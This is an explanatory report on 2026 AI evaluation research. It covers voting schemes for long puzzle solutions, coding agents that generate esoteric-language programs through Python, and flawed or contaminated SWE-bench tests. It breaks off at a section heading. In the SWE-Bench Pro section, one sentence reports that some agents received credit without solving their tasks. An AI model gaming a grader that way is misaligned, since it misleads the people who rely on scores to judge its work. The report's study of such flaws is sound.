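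In this arrangement, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. This is strong evidence that ordinary attempts collapse because the model does everything in one long text, and that the individual moves don't get harder.

An error rate of even one in a thousand would still ruin a million-move solution, so Meyerson and colleagues added voting. For every move, they collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that the answers are independent, and that there is only one tempting wrong answer. The right answer then wins by a lead of k votes with probability

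p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99.9% and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The next table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle.

| Accuracy per answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

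In practice, the model's answers aren't fully independent. It repeatedly made mistakes on some positions, and one needed 18 rounds of answers before a winner emerged. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that confused answers tended to be long or badly formatted. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. So the researchers discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. As a result, the first two votes on a move were both wrong less often.

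The system solved the whole puzzle without error. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total, to do what a short program does in moments. People had supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves, and software kept the record between calls, which left the model very little to decide. The experiment demonstrated reliable execution, as intended, but provides little evidence about whether a model could organize such a job itself.

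### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. By the same formula, if a model is right 40% of the time on some step, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its chance of success on that step to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead reduces it to 2%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checker Jumping. The prompt included a direct strategy for choosing each move, so the models didn't have to search. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, which is low enough for voting to correct. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few.

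In Checker Jumping, the models usually chose the right move but then wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. On the puzzle's hardest steps, o4-mini dropped a checker from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 added one to a long row of blue ones. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, so the disks are harder to miscount. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent many of the errors, but they didn't test this.

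The proposed remedy, LEAD, collects several answers for each move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. The system discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest on the current move. Starting from the earlier position can help because a model that gets a move wrong when it starts at the current position may get it right when it arrives there from an easier one.

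| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

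GPT-5.2's results with voting go from 100% to 0% and then up to 96% as the puzzle gets longer. A single step that a model consistently gets wrong is enough to make it fail, so a model that succeeds on a long task may still fail on a slightly shorter one. The hard steps differed between models, which suggests that a mixed group might vote better than copies of one model.

LEAD is expensive. GPT-5.2 used about 44 million tokens for each attempt at the largest puzzle, or roughly 135,000 per move.

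### When the model has to remember

A model can work on these puzzles in isolated calls because the current position contains nearly everything it needs. In many real tasks, the model has to keep track of earlier results itself. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested this with MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. MD5 keeps four large numbers and updates them in 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model, gpt-oss-120b, had to copy the right numbers into each of 196 tool calls.

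With the provider where the model did best, 34 of 105 sessions produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Pai and Xian report this as a success rate of 62%. The success rate across all sessions is 20%, but this understates the model's performance because the 71 sessions without a code include runs that the researchers aborted during development. If errors were independent, success rates of 62% and 20% would imply error rates of about 0.25% and 0.8% per call.

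The MD5 task became harder when the system deleted the model's earlier reasoning after each turn. Sessions then usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls, because the conversation was the model's only memory. This is consistent with the Hanoi results, since software put the complete position into each Hanoi prompt and old text could only distract the model.

Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic tools with a second copy of the model and took a majority vote of three answers. Voting corrected most of the arithmetic slips. The remaining failures came mainly from the copy running the procedure, which put numbers in the wrong order or skipped calls. In seven long runs, it jumped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed.

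### Newer models and everyday tasks

The newest model in these puzzle experiments is GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé ran at low reasoning effort, so the collapse at eight disks doesn't show that the models of December 2026 would fail there. The closest recent evidence is Mohsenvand's October 2026 test of addition, in which GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 sums of 1,000-digit numbers right without tools. Such a sum has about as many columns as a ten-disk puzzle has moves. A model that can do this may well be able to solve ten disks, but columns of digits are easier to keep track of than three changing stacks.

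Long computer tasks were still difficult for the leading models of mid-2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on office-style work across several applications. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks lasting under 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each earned nearly half of the available partial credit, so they often did much of a task without finishing it. Longer tasks probably also contain harder steps, so length alone may not explain the drop.

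One way everyday tasks are more forgiving than the Tower of Hanoi is that an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. In *CLASHarness* (2026), an October test of agents that operate computers, 1.6% of GPT-6 Astra's steps and 0.9% of Claude Opus 5's produced a tool error. GPT-6 Astra's runs averaged 26 steps, and under Apple's scoring, a 1.6% error rate would spoil about a third of runs that long. But a tool error comes with a message, so the agent can correct the command. It gets no such warning when it copies a wrong number from one document to another, and every later step may depend on that number.

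## Easy programming tasks in rare programming languages

Language models can easily write a Python program that adds two whole numbers, one of the first exercises in a programming course. The exercise is much harder in a language that has no variables and can't store a number above 255 in one place. In 2026, two overlapping teams gave models easy exercises in languages like this and got results that look contradictory. In March, the best models solved between 0% and 11% of the problems, depending on the language. In June, the best agent solved 319 out of 320.

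### Five rare languages

Both teams used esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or experiments instead of for practical work. A program in Brainfuck, the best known of them, works on a long row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The language has eight commands:

- `>` and `<` move one cell to the right or left.
- `+` and `-` raise or lower the number in the current cell by one.
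- `,` reads one character of input into the cell, and `.` prints the cell as a character.
- `[` and `]` repeat the commands between them until the current cell holds zero.

The program `,[.,]` copies its input. It reads a character and, as long as there is one, prints it and reads the next.

Adding two numbers takes far more work. Brainfuck reads the number 57 as the characters 5 and 7 and stores them as the codes 53 and 55. A sum above 255 doesn't fit in one cell, so the program has to store the digits in separate cells and carry between them, as in addition by hand. The cells have no names, so the programmer has to remember what each one is for.

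A Befunge-98 program is a grid of one-character commands. A pointer moves across the grid and carries them out, and `>`, `<`, `^` and `v` change its direction. Addition is easy, since `&&+.@` reads two numbers, adds them, prints the result and stops. Programs with loops and decisions are harder, because moving one character can send the pointer down a different path.

Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which "a big big cat" stands for the number 4. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, including numbers, out of functions.

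### Writing the program directly

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 problems at four levels of difficulty. The easiest include printing "Hello World" and counting vowels, and the hardest include converting Roman numerals and counting the pairs in a list that are out of order. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one per language.

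For the rare languages, the researchers tried five ways of prompting:

- The model received documentation for the language and the problem, and wrote one answer.
- It also saw three solved examples in the same language.
- It could revise its program in up to five rounds, after seeing what the program did on each test.
- A second call to a model commented on the failures before each revision.
- One call planned the solution in plain steps, another translated the plan into the rare language, and a third criticized the result.

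Each response could be up to 32,000 tokens long, and the models couldn't use tools or the web.

The best score with any method was 11.2% in Befunge-98, 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and 0% in Whitespace. Every problem solved was among the 20 easiest. Seeing test results helped most, and adding comments from a second call gave no further improvement. Showing the models solved examples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. With eight attempts at each problem and no feedback, no model solved more than 8.8% of the problems in any language.

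The models failed in different ways depending on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of their programs followed the rules of the language, and many ran to the end but gave the wrong output. In Whitespace, no program was valid. The models added visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Under the rules of Whitespace, letters are ignored but the spaces between words still count as commands, so these answers would probably have failed even in software that skipped the letters.

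In the March version of the study, Sharma and Chopra concluded that high scores in familiar languages increasingly reflect memorization instead of reasoning. They dropped this claim from the abstract of their May revision. One of them had solved most of the problems using only an interpreter, which runs the programs, and the same documentation the models had. This shows that the documentation was enough for a person who, unlike the models, could test programs freely.

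### Agents with a workspace

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to six agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems for a language in one long session and could keep files from one problem to the next. It could run its programs any number of times on inputs it made up. It then had three chances to submit a program to the six official tests.

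| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

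The researchers ran each agent three times in each language, and the number of problems it solved never varied by more than two between runs. The gaps between agents are much wider here than on more familiar work such as SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, where GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 are less than two percentage points apart.

Access to an interpreter doesn't explain the improvement by itself. According to the March study's project page, Sharma and Chopra also tested two agents with an interpreter, and the better one scored 13.8% in Brainfuck, about twice the best score from prompting alone. Those agents used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models probably account for part of the later gain. In June, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had unlimited test runs but solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems.

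The instructions differed too. The June instructions told agents not to move on from an unsolved problem while they had submissions left. The documentation or the interpreter may also have changed. Sharma and Chopra print a program in the Shakespeare language as a verified solution, and it contains the line "You are 72", but the June instructions list that exact line as invalid.

The June agents had less help in one respect. After a failed submission, they learned how many tests the program had passed, while the March models that could revise their answers saw the input and expected output of every test.

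It is unclear which models produced the first study's scores, so the results don't show that the same model went from 11% to nearly 100%. The March version gives GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 exactly the same scores, with and without solved examples, as the May revision gives GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, respectively. The weakest June agent may also be mislabeled, because the settings listed for Kimi K2.5 name an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

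### A program that writes the program

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. The instructions didn't suggest this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

Suppose a Brainfuck program is at cell 2 and must add 3 to a carry stored in cell 7. The agent can write a Python function that takes the name "carry" and the number 3. The function looks up the carry's position, five cells to the right, and outputs `>>>>>+++`. The agent can then work with named quantities while the Python code tracks the cells and generates the symbols. Larger functions can combine smaller ones to add two digits, compare two numbers or print a result.

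Claude Opus 4.6 began using this method partway through its Brainfuck session. It wrote the first three programs by hand, in 102, 5 and 115 bytes (one byte per symbol). The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, either of which could be negative, and its handwritten program of 1,884 bytes failed. Claude then wrote a small Python library that generates Brainfuck and used it to produce a 24,500-byte program, which passed all six tests. It kept using the library, and its next program, which multiplied two numbers, was 27,631 bytes.

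The longer program worked because it stored each number as a sign and a series of digits, and because Python generated each repeated pattern the same way every time. Writing the program by hand would have been very risky because, if errors were independent, a model would need an error rate of about one in 35,000 symbols to have an even chance of getting all 24,500 symbols right.

In another recorded session, under looser rules, Claude Opus 4.6's first Python generator for this problem produced a Brainfuck program that passed only two of the six tests. The program stored each number in a single cell and couldn't handle minus signs. The agent rewrote the generator instead of patching the Brainfuck. Much later in the session, to compute the least common multiple of two numbers, it planned to combine its existing methods for multiplying and for finding the greatest common divisor.

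### Forbidding the method and sharing it

To test how much the method mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write the rare languages directly. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. They report that Whitespace and Shakespeare scores barely changed.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the method, because removing the agents' command line stopped them from running a Python generator and also from using scripts for other purposes, such as testing many inputs at once. The stronger agents still solved 27 and 29 problems, more than five times the best Brainfuck result from prompting in the first experiment, which was five. They could therefore write some Brainfuck directly, though far less than they could produce through Python.

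Python wasn't essential. With JavaScript, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, a less common but still widely used language, they solved 55 and 79.

The researchers then tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. In one version, they gave the agents written advice drawn from Claude Opus 4.6's session, such as using Python to generate the program, storing numbers as digits and testing unusual inputs. In the other, they added a small code library that contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

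| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Knowing the idea was evidently not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use working parts for Brainfuck but seldom built them reliably, and Claude Haiku 4.5 could hardly use them at all. However, the library had an advantage over ordinary documentation because it came mostly from an agent that had already worked on the same 80 problems, so its functions were likely to be the ones needed.

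The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. For that language, the library contained only a Befunge-98 simulator written in Python. GPT-5.4 mini could already test its programs without limit, yet with the library it went from solving 15 problems to solving 64. A simulator that the agent can read and change may make it easier to see where a program goes wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

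More test runs and more tokens didn't help every agent. When Sharma and colleagues varied the limit on test runs from three per problem to unlimited, Claude Opus 4.6 improved as the limit rose, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used. Once Opus had built a library, each further problem took fewer tokens.

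### Are these languages rare or just hard?

Low scores in Brainfuck may show only that Brainfuck is hard. In notes for the lecture *A Brief Introduction to Esoteric Languages*, Wayne traces both Brainfuck and Befunge to a 1993 language intended to be very hard to understand. Brainfuck took that aim further. Most people who know Python would also struggle with Brainfuck, which would not mean that they had only memorized Python.

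Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new discoveries in mathematics, so difficulty alone shouldn't reduce their scores to a few percent. The comparison is weak because a proof and a Brainfuck program are hard in different ways. Much of the work in Brainfuck is keeping track of cells over thousands of symbols, and models can lose track in long procedures even when the rules are familiar, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Sharma and Chopra also weaken their own reply when they introduce the problems, because there they call the exotic design of the languages a more important obstacle than rarity.

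Rarity is also hard to measure. Sharma and Chopra counted GitHub projects that their owners had labelled with a language's name. Python had 684,596, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. The labels are optional, and a project labelled "brainfuck" may contain an interpreter written in another language and hardly any Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues counted files instead and found about 100,000 times as many for Python as for Brainfuck, a ratio roughly 300 times as large as the one from labels. Neither count covers private training data.

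The next table compares rarity with the results.

| Language | Labelled projects | Files per million Python files | Best score from prompting | Average of the six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | about 10 | 6.2% | 35% |
| Whitespace | 125 | about 1 | 0% | 84% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | about 1 | 11.2% | 48% |
| Unlambda | 25 | not given | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | about 0.1 | 2.5% | 48% |

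The agents did worst in Brainfuck, the most common of the four languages they used, which suggests that rarity was not their main obstacle. Whitespace is a better example of a language that is hard because it is unfamiliar. Its commands are simple, such as storing a number or adding two numbers, but models have seen few complete programs made of invisible characters. Prompting alone produced no valid program, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved every problem after writing an 84-line Python program to translate readable commands into spaces, tabs and line breaks.

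Similarity to a known language also matters. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) covers four other rare languages, including Pyth, a relative of Python. Sharma and Chopra report that examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than in any of the five languages they tested themselves. A model can apply more of what it knows about Python to Pyth than to Brainfuck.

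A better-controlled test would use invented languages of equal difficulty and vary how many examples of each a model saw in training. Sharma and Chopra say they would need something like this to establish the cause. Until someone runs such a test, it is unclear how much of the fall from 100% in Python to 11% or less in the rare languages is due to their difficulty and how much to their unfamiliarity.

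### Does translation count as extrapolation?

Whether the June agents extrapolated beyond their training data depends partly on whether the task was to write Brainfuck or to produce a working Brainfuck program.

There is a good case that the agents avoided the unfamiliar part, since models have seen an enormous amount of Python and programs that generate other programs are common. When the two strongest agents had to write Brainfuck itself, they failed on about two-thirds of the problems. On this view, the experiment is like letting a model add two 1,000-digit numbers by running code. The answer is correct, but it shows little about how the model would do without the tool.

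Writing a generator arguably counts as extrapolation, because the generator works only if it follows the unfamiliar rules. Each function has to produce symbols that do the right thing in Brainfuck, and the agent has to run the results to find and correct its misunderstandings. The weaker agents also knew Python but gained little from being told about the method, which suggests that it took more than remembering a trick. Professional programmers work in much the same way. Few of them write the instructions that a processor carries out, because other programs translate their code.

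Memorized answers probably don't explain the June scores. The problems came out in March, shortly after GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although the models' training data may have contained other Brainfuck programs. The tests were public by May, so an agent with internet access could in principle have looked them up. But an agent that had the tests should also have done well when writing Brainfuck directly, and neither model did.

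The agents shifted much of the work into a language they had practised heavily, so Sharma and Chopra's claim in March that success on these problems "can only come from genuine reasoning transfer" is too strong. The working programs should still count as extrapolation by the agent as a whole, including its tools. They are weak evidence about tasks that the agent can't translate exactly into familiar terms or can't check by running the result, and both limits apply to altered riddles.

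### Private and little-used languages

Many companies have their own languages or configuration formats that rarely appear on the public web. Sharma and colleagues present esoteric languages as a stand-in for these, but neither experiment tested a company's own language. Such a language is usually easier than Brainfuck because its designers intended it for practical use. But its documentation may be incomplete, and a mistake may show up only when the code runs alongside the company's other systems.

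The experiments suggest that letting a strong agent run code and see the result is likely to help it a great deal. Tested helper functions may help a mid-range agent more than a page of advice. A company should also try several agents on its own tasks before choosing one, since agents with nearly equal scores on common languages can score very differently on a rare one.

Generated code is also awkward to maintain. Nobody can comfortably review a 24,500-byte program that adds two numbers, so a company would have to keep the Python generator and treat it as the real source code. Its staff would have to check that the generator does what they want and that it follows the rules of the private language in cases the tests didn't cover.

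## Repairing existing software

Language models are far more familiar with repairing popular Python projects than with writing Brainfuck, and the best agents pass nearly every task on the standard tests. But those tests have had serious flaws, and the agents may be recalling some of the repairs from memory.

### How a bug report becomes a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task started as a report on GitHub that a developer later resolved with a patch, which is a change to the code. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, just as a maintainer of the project would see them. It must then write its own patch without seeing the developer's patch or the tests.

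One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the report on the problem, Django's login code queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The developer fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

Two sets of hidden tests decide whether an agent's patch passes:

- Some tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the fault. For the Django task, such a test could log in without a username and check that no query takes place.
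- Other tests pass both before and after the fix, and show whether the patch has broken anything else.

A patch has to pass all of the tests. But the project's developers wrote them to check their own patch, and had no reason to make them fair to other solutions.

### Verified and the tests that rejected good work

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner set of 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them from 1,699 that engineers had reviewed, with three people checking each task. Verified became the usual way to compare coding models, and the best score had reached 80.9% by 23 February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting its own results. OpenAI urged other developers to stop too, citing flawed tests and contamination.

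The evidence on flawed tests came from an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to show type information, and its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that called the function something else would fail.
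- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one case, the developer's patch had fixed three faults at once. The task described one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to Verified as a whole. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed, which is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

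These flaws make later scores look suspicious. OpenAI called the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Yet the model that Vals AI listed at 97.0% in September 2026 failed only 15 of 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed well what the tests required or memorized the original fixes. The audit may also have overstated how hard the tasks were.

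At least one case provides direct evidence of memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its revision

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its public part had 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks required larger changes and came with fuller instructions written by people.

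In July 2026, about five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew it and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review led by AI agents had found 200 broken tasks, and one by engineers had found 249. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of tasks that were unsolvable as written at 15% to 24%.

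Dan and colleagues published a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 480. The revised version has 642 tasks. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests required something unstated | 119 | 22 | Too low |
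| Instructions contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Tests missed part of the change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Instructions gave away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The original was better than the total of 480 suggests. For 223 of the tasks, the only task-specific repair was to the files that control grading, for example to stop the system from running all of a project's tests when only a few mattered.

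Two rounds of checks by AI agents flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which flags were justified. When the instructions were faulty, an engineer corrected them. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. When the tests were faulty, the team usually discarded the task, because rewriting a test to suit the instructions would have changed what the benchmark measured.

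One of the repaired tasks asks for a scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test includes an application whose display name the scanner can't read, in a folder called `Sample.app`. The test accepts only the name `Sample`. The original instructions didn't say to remove `.app`, and they told agents to preserve names exactly, apart from trimming spaces. Some agents reported `Sample.app`, and no agent passed. The new instructions say to use the folder's name without the extension, and all five systems the researchers then tried solved the task.

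Dan and colleagues compared results before and after 27 such repairs to instructions. Every system had failed 18 of those tasks before the repair, and all the leading systems solved 15 of the 18 afterwards. Those failures were therefore weak evidence of how well the models could program. The new instructions make the job easier in one respect, since real bug reports often omit such details and a developer has to ask or guess.

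Some agents had also received credit without solving their tasks, and the revision closed this off.

According to the table, about seven times as many tasks made scores too low as made them too high. That ratio may be misleading, because a faulty patch that passes is harder to notice than a correct one that fails.

### Results on the revised tasks

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues also selected a hard set of 51 tasks, each failed by at least two of five model families. The table shows eight of the eleven systems they tested.

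| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Differences among the top few systems are too small to mean much. Even the hard set doesn't reliably separate the first four, though it does separate the weaker ones. The researchers edited the instructions of 39 hard tasks after choosing them, so flaws they later fixed may have caused some of the original difficulty.

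Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash did far worse than Claude Sonnet 5 on the hard set, but it failed only about 12 of the other 591 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 38.

### Fixes from memory

Dan and colleagues stopped agents from looking up solutions during the test, but they acknowledge that the models may have memorized the solutions in training, because the fixes in V2 are older than the models. When OpenAI looked for memorized fixes in February, it found fewer in SWE-Bench Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The models at the top of the V2 table came out after OpenAI's check.

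Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested recall by asking models to name a file that needed changing, given only the project's name and the text of a bug report. The best result on SWE-bench Verified was 76%, by o3, compared with at most 53% on tasks from other popular Python projects. Some reports mention the file, but o3 still scored 70% on Verified when the researchers left those reports out.

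Naming the right file is weak evidence that a model remembers the fix. An experienced Django developer could also guess where the login code is, and file names may be easier to guess in some projects. But models also did worse on newer reports from the same projects. General familiarity with a project doesn't explain that as well.

The Django login task gives stronger evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's number and part of one sentence from its report, and the model reproduced the two lines the developer had added. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same report in five separate sessions. The model wrote the same patch each time, in about five seconds, without seeing the code.

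Song found complete recall of this kind on only two of the nine tasks. On another task, Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted the original code from memory when OpenAI asked for it, but Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the problem and gave varying answers. The two models may have memorized different things, or a model may be able to recite a fix without relying on it when solving the task.

### How much does memory raise the score?

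In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in Verified without changing what the code does. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it near the fault. In one example, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
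| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Gemini's drop may be the largest because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization.

Renaming hurt performance the most, while rewording the report made little or no difference. In one Django task, an agent went almost straight to the fault in the original project and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, it produced the same patch but needed 217 actions, most likely because it could no longer find the code by name and had to search for it.

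Disguised names might lower a model's score even on unfamiliar code, because good names help everyone. A developer who had never seen Django would also find a query harder to recognize if it were called a ledger. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini, and its score stayed at 17.3%. This suggests that the disguise hurts mainly when the model knows the original. However, 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had done as much harm as it did on Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

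The benefit of memory may be shrinking. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) identified tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data and recalculated published scores without them. On tasks of medium difficulty, the ten best entries lost more than a fifth of their success rate. The effect fell from 40% for 2023 to 5% for 2025. Chen and colleagues found larger drops in some 2026 models, but they mostly tested small, cheap ones, which may depend more on familiar names.

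### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Tests can reveal that a patch is wrong, but *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that passing them doesn't show the patch is right. A leaderboard that counts every passing patch as a solution therefore relies on the assumption that all of them are correct.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stronger tests for Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, written by the 30 leading agents at the time. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, about 20%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

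One of these tasks was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developer's patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail if someone's settings stored a password such as 12345 as a number.

A patch can also fix the reported fault and leave a related one behind. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task that changes how `escape()` handles special characters in web pages. Another function, `urlize()`, needed a matching change, but no test covered it, so a version of the patch without that change passed all the tests.

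If researchers derive a stronger test from the developer's patch, it may require something that the report never mentioned, which is the same problem OpenAI found in the old tests. Yu and colleagues checked for this and found new tests that were too closely tied to the patch in 53 of the 500 tasks. They corrected or removed those tests before calculating the results, but the 20% figure still depends on their judgement of what each task required.

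Other studies give lower figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches written by an early agent based on GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses an audit of 877 passing patches from three systems. When the auditors ran all of each project's tests instead of only the selected ones, 68 patches (about 8%) failed.

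The same audit shows why nobody can give an exact rate. In automatically generated tests, 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the developer's patch on some input. People then examined 77 of those patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the correct behaviour was unclear.

Weak tests probably remain in V2 as well. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half of a sample of 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, similar to the share in Verified. The revision removed or repaired only 34 tasks because of weak tests, and the engineers did not write new tests to look for more. Some of the patches behind Claude Opus 5's 99.4% may therefore be wrong, but none of these studies examined them.

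### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

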